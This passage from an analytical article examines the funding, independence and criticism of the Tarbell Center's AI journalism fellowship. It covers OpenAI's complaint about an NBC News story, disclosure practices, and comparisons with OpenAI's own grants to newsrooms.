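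The funders' own pages confirm only part of the database's total. Open Philanthropy announced a $575,000 grant to Training for Good for the fellowship and general costs. A later version of the announcement, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, gives the amount as $999,000 and dates the increase to February 2025. The higher amount is about 4% of what the database attributes to Coefficient Giving.

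The Future of Life Institute's $150,000 gift falls within the range of $100,000 to $1 million that the Tarbell Center reported, according to the Washington Examiner. The newspaper found no such gift in the institute's tax filings up to the end of 2023, and a directory entry for the Tarbell Center dates the gift to 2024.

Stipends probably account for a small part of the $26 million. Sixteen fellows at $70,000, the maximum the Center quoted to donors in 2025, would cost about $1.1 million a year. The rest has to cover staff, training, reporting grants, residencies and the Center's own publication, Transformer. Some of it may be for the large newsroom grants the Center announced in October 2026.

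Open Philanthropy placed its grant in its program for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", rather than describing it as support for journalism in general. Manifund likewise lists the Center under AI safety and advocacy, though the Center may not have chosen those labels.

### The NBC News story

In early August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. On October 10, Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of trying to undermine California's AI safety bill through intimidation, using its court battle with Elon Musk as a pretext. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) covered the accusation the same day. Four days later, Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy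 officer, Jason Kwon, had played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

On October 15, 2025, NBC News published its fellow's story, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*. It reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which they considered overly broad and a form of intimidation. OpenAI suggested that the groups were connected to Musk.

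Tani credits NBC with breaking the news, but Fortune and Puck, Krietzberg's outlet, had already covered Encode's case. NBC added evidence that Encode's case was one of several. Neither Fortune nor Puck is known to have had a Tarbell fellow at the time, so the subject evidently interested reporters whom the Center wasn't paying.

OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that the Tarbell Center had paid the story's author and that one of the Center's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure. According to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting but did not dispute the findings. OpenAI declined to comment to him, so this account of its complaint is not the company's own.

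OpenAI was right about the disclosure, because readers needed to know about the institute's gift to judge for themselves whether it had bought favorable coverage. It is hard to see how it could have, since the gift was less than 1% of the Center's recorded income and probably came at least nine months before the story.

The Center's own publication, Transformer, already had a suitable rule. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), last updated five weeks before NBC's story, promises a disclosure whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Host newsrooms don't have to follow that policy. Abu-Fadel says the Center asks them to disclose its support, but that is weaker than requiring it as a condition of the placement.

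Naming only the Center would not have been enough here, since few readers know who funds it. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) warns newsrooms that build tools with an AI company's money against disclosing only the intermediary that passed it on. The same advice applies when a fellow's story features one of the Center's donors. An editor would need to check the people and groups in each story against the Center's list of funders, which takes a few minutes.

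### The case against the fellowship

The fellowship's critics include accelerationists, who want AI development to move quickly with few restrictions. Tani reported that they believe newsrooms are accepting free labor and giving one ideology an advantage. A free reporter is worth a lot to an outlet that is cutting staff, and its editors may hesitate to upset the funder.

The critics' argument about selection is more serious, because it doesn't require anyone to interfere with a story. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, argues that an organization doesn't need to edit reporters' copy if it can choose which reporters to fund, and that whoever pays for a beat will eventually shape it.

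Dossier wrote mainly about the Center's reporting grants. A panel scores those applications, and the Center's staff decide when the judges disagree. Each grant applicant proposes a particular story, so the people who choose the winners also choose stories. Fellows get their assignments from editors at the host newsroom, so the argument is weaker for placements. It still partly applies, because editors interview only candidates who have passed the Center's work test and interview.

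The Tarbell Center says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But understanding and alignment are harder to separate than this suggests. In its 2025 appeal to donors, the Center listed journalists' skepticism about transformative AI and its risks among the reasons newsrooms would fail to cover the subject urgently enough. It said they were skeptical partly because few of them had engaged deeply with the evidence. An interviewer who believes this could sincerely mark down a well-informed skeptic for not understanding AI. Blind grading wouldn't prevent this, because graders would still see the applicant's opinions.

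Applicants also select themselves. The 2025 call asked for people concerned about the dangers of AI, so someone who thought those dangers were exaggerated was unlikely to apply. The Center has since dropped that wording.

Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Dossier describes Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Coefficient Giving, as a major shareholder in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. If so, he could gain from stories that damage OpenAI. Neither Dossier nor Tani offers evidence that he has had any part in choosing a fellow or a story.

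### What the firewall covers

Cillian Crosson, the Center's executive director, describes two firewalls, according to Abu-Fadel. One keeps donors out of the Center's work, and the other keeps the Center out of the journalism at the newsrooms it supports. The Center also publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000. In December 2025, Crosson told Tani that the Center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He also said it was telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of answering it.

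Others involved agree with him, though most have a stake in the arrangement. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the philanthropy was not involved in coverage decisions. She used to be the executive editor of TIME, the outlet that has hosted fellows most often. An unnamed executive at another outlet that has worked with the Center accused OpenAI of "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Kevin Roose said the Center had not interfered editorially when it worked with Casey Newton's newsletter, but when he said this, his new show with Newton was receiving a grant from the Center.

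The best defense of the arrangement is that editors have their own reputations to protect. They assign the stories, can refuse to run them and, as Semafor showed, can end a placement. Even the Washington Examiner accepts that fellows' work goes through the same fact-checking as everything else their host outlets publish. A donor who wanted a slanted story would have to get it past editors who do not work for the Center and who would be blamed if the story were wrong.

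None of this settles whether the money affects hiring or the choice of beats. The usual standard for nonprofit newsrooms is narrower. Proof News' *Donors* uses the Institute for Nonprofit News's wording, which calls for a firewall between "news coverage decisions and sources of all revenue". A newsroom could follow that rule and still have more AI reporters than it would have chosen without the money.

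Suppose an outlet can afford one new reporter and chooses to cover housing. The Center then offers to pay for a reporter to cover AI, and the outlet accepts. Nobody tells either reporter what to write, so the firewall holds, but a larger share of the outlet's reporters now cover AI. If the outlet had already planned to hire an AI reporter, it can use the Center's money for that job and spend the salary it saves on a housing reporter, and the mix doesn't change.

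The Center hopes for the first of these outcomes. It told donors in 2025 that it wanted every major newsroom to have a dedicated team that deeply understands the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI. It also wanted reporters to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change, and aimed to support 10,000 stories by 2030. Even if the Center never sees a draft, it has goals for what newsrooms cover.

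News organizations can limit this effect by deciding what they need before they look for money. The news agency AP starts with its own priorities, then looks for foundations that fund those areas and checks that each one is committed to editorial independence. Even so, priorities that appeal to a foundation are more likely to get done. If a host newsroom wanted an AI reporter before the Center offered one, the fellowship would be close to AP's model.

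More AI coverage isn't necessarily a distortion. If newsrooms had too few reporters to examine some of the world's most powerful companies, the subsidy corrects a shortage, and it may produce favorable stories as well as critical ones. The more awkward problem is that fellows and hosts may want further money from the Center, which can pay to extend a placement and gives grants to reporters and newsrooms. A fellow hoping for another year has a reason to avoid embarrassing the Center or its donors, even if nobody asks for restraint. No fellow is known to have done this, but a story that a reporter decided not to pitch would be very hard to detect.

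### The Washington Examiner's review

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 cohort to see whether fellows' coverage was slanted. It reported that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and that many of the fellows' angles were popular with safety advocates in the effective altruism movement.

The newspaper published no counts and did not compare fellows with other AI reporters. Almost anyone covering AI in 2025 would probably have written often about safety and regulation, when lawmakers were debating bills such as California's. The review therefore can't show that fellows wrote about these topics unusually often.

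The examples also go beyond the theory behind them, and include chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, misinformation, cheating, bigotry, data security and data centers' energy use. Many reporters with no interest in effective altruism write about these subjects. Only one example, AI models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the loss of control that many of the Center's donors fear most.

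The article also gives an alternative explanation, which is that negative headlines attract more readers, so editors have their own reason to want critical stories about AI, whoever pays the reporter.

A fairer test would compare fellows with staff AI reporters at the same outlet in the same months, with the stories assessed by readers who did not know who wrote them. If fellows wrote more about catastrophic risk, that might be because of how the Center selects them or because an editor brought in a fellow specifically to cover safety.

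### Should newsrooms refuse the money?

Tani objects that trust in the media is at a record low, and that readers may reasonably distrust a reporter whose salary comes from a group with a viewpoint on the story. He doesn't accuse fellows of bad work, and he thinks OpenAI deserves scrutiny. He sees the fellowship as part of a wider loosening of boundaries in the news business, in which outlets take a cut when readers buy products the outlets recommend. A media ethics specialist he asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

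His point about trust applies even if the firewall works perfectly. Better disclosure could reduce trust in the short run by alerting readers to funding they hadn't noticed. That is hardly a reason to hide the funding, but an editor has to decide whether the extra reporting is worth some readers' suspicion.

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, opposes vetting donors for their politics or business practices. He argues that a newsroom that bans some donors invites doubts about whether it could cover them fairly, and seems to endorse the donors it accepts. The Center took a different approach when it returned the Manifund donations.

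Tofel also worries less about individual philanthropy from AI fortunes than about corporate money, because he expects many donors with different motives. That is less reassuring in the Center's case, where one philanthropy has supplied 89% of the money. Tallinn and the other named funders also share much of Coefficient Giving's concern about AI risk.

The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism about global issues, made a different complaint in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), warning that large technology companies were "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The center seems to worry that talk of future catastrophe or unstoppable progress distracts from what AI is already doing to people. Its own fellows are investigating data centers and other infrastructure, surveillance, and the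 models governments use to make decisions.

The Pulitzer Center did not name the Tarbell Center, which is a nonprofit and not a technology company. The criticism of extinction narratives would still apply to some of the Tarbell Center's donors. That criticism is almost the opposite of the complaint from accelerationists, who think the press is already too hard on AI companies.

The Pulitzer Center also has funders with views of their own. One is Humanity AI, a group of philanthropies that has announced more than $18 million in grants for causes including workers' rights, democratic institutions and journalism, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Effie Webb, one of the Pulitzer Center's new fellows, works at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which has also hosted a Tarbell fellow. Taking support from funders who disagree may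 protect a newsroom better than looking for a funder with no views.

### OpenAI's own spending on journalism

OpenAI has also paid American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, by Tofel's count, and he says one-off gifts make the total considerably larger. Much of the money goes through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, which both support local news. Tofel discloses that both occasionally hire him as a consultant.

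In July 2026, OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). The Lenfest program looks more like the Tarbell Fellowship. OpenAI and Microsoft gave each participating outlet $500,000 to hire an "AI fellow" for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). The Seattle Times, now a Tarbell Center partner newsroom, planned to use AI for advertising analytics and sales support.

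Tofel's $25 million isn't directly comparable to the Center's $26 million. Tofel counted cash that reached newsrooms, while the Center's figure is the income of an intermediary with its own staff and publication.

Lenfest's fellows build tools and work on the business, so OpenAI isn't paying them to report on OpenAI. The Tarbell Center pays people to write the news, so its money supports the coverage more directly. But newsrooms have to cover OpenAI, and some are suing it for copyright infringement. Tofel thinks OpenAI's donations are almost certainly a form of marketing that might also soften demands for regulation or taxes. He trusts editors to stay independent, but warns that larger sums make it more tempting not to offend the donor.

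If OpenAI wanted only a disclosure, its complaint to NBC is consistent with its own spending on news. Axios ended its report on the renewed grant by disclosing that OpenAI helps pay for Axios's expansion into several cities. NBC could have published a similar note with its fellow's story from the start.

### The $10 million grants program

The Center is about to become a much larger funder of newsrooms. In its 2025 appeal, it planned to spend $500,000 in 2026 testing grants to institutions. In October 2026, it announced that it would distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, but some projects may receive several million dollars.

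The first two grants total $730,000, and both involve NPR. NPR's Power and Influence team receives $250,000. The other $480,000 is for "Machine Gods", a video show that Roose and Newton make in partnership with NPR, so NPR may not receive all of it.

Recipients and host newsrooms keep control of editorial decisions, but the Center has published a list of subjects it wants to support. The list includes frontier AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, AI in China, effects on jobs, and AI's "transformative potential", which leaves room for optimistic stories. Abu-Fadel says the political priority is to examine how AI companies and groups aligned with them influence politics and regulation. Philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving also spend money on AI policy, and a grant to investigate their influence would be good evidence that the Center is independent of its donors.

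NPR is also on the fellowship's list of partner newsrooms. If it takes a fellow, the Center will pay a reporter's salary as well as supporting a reporting team and a show. If Semafor ended its placement, it would lose one free reporter. An NPR editor in the same position might also worry about the next grant.
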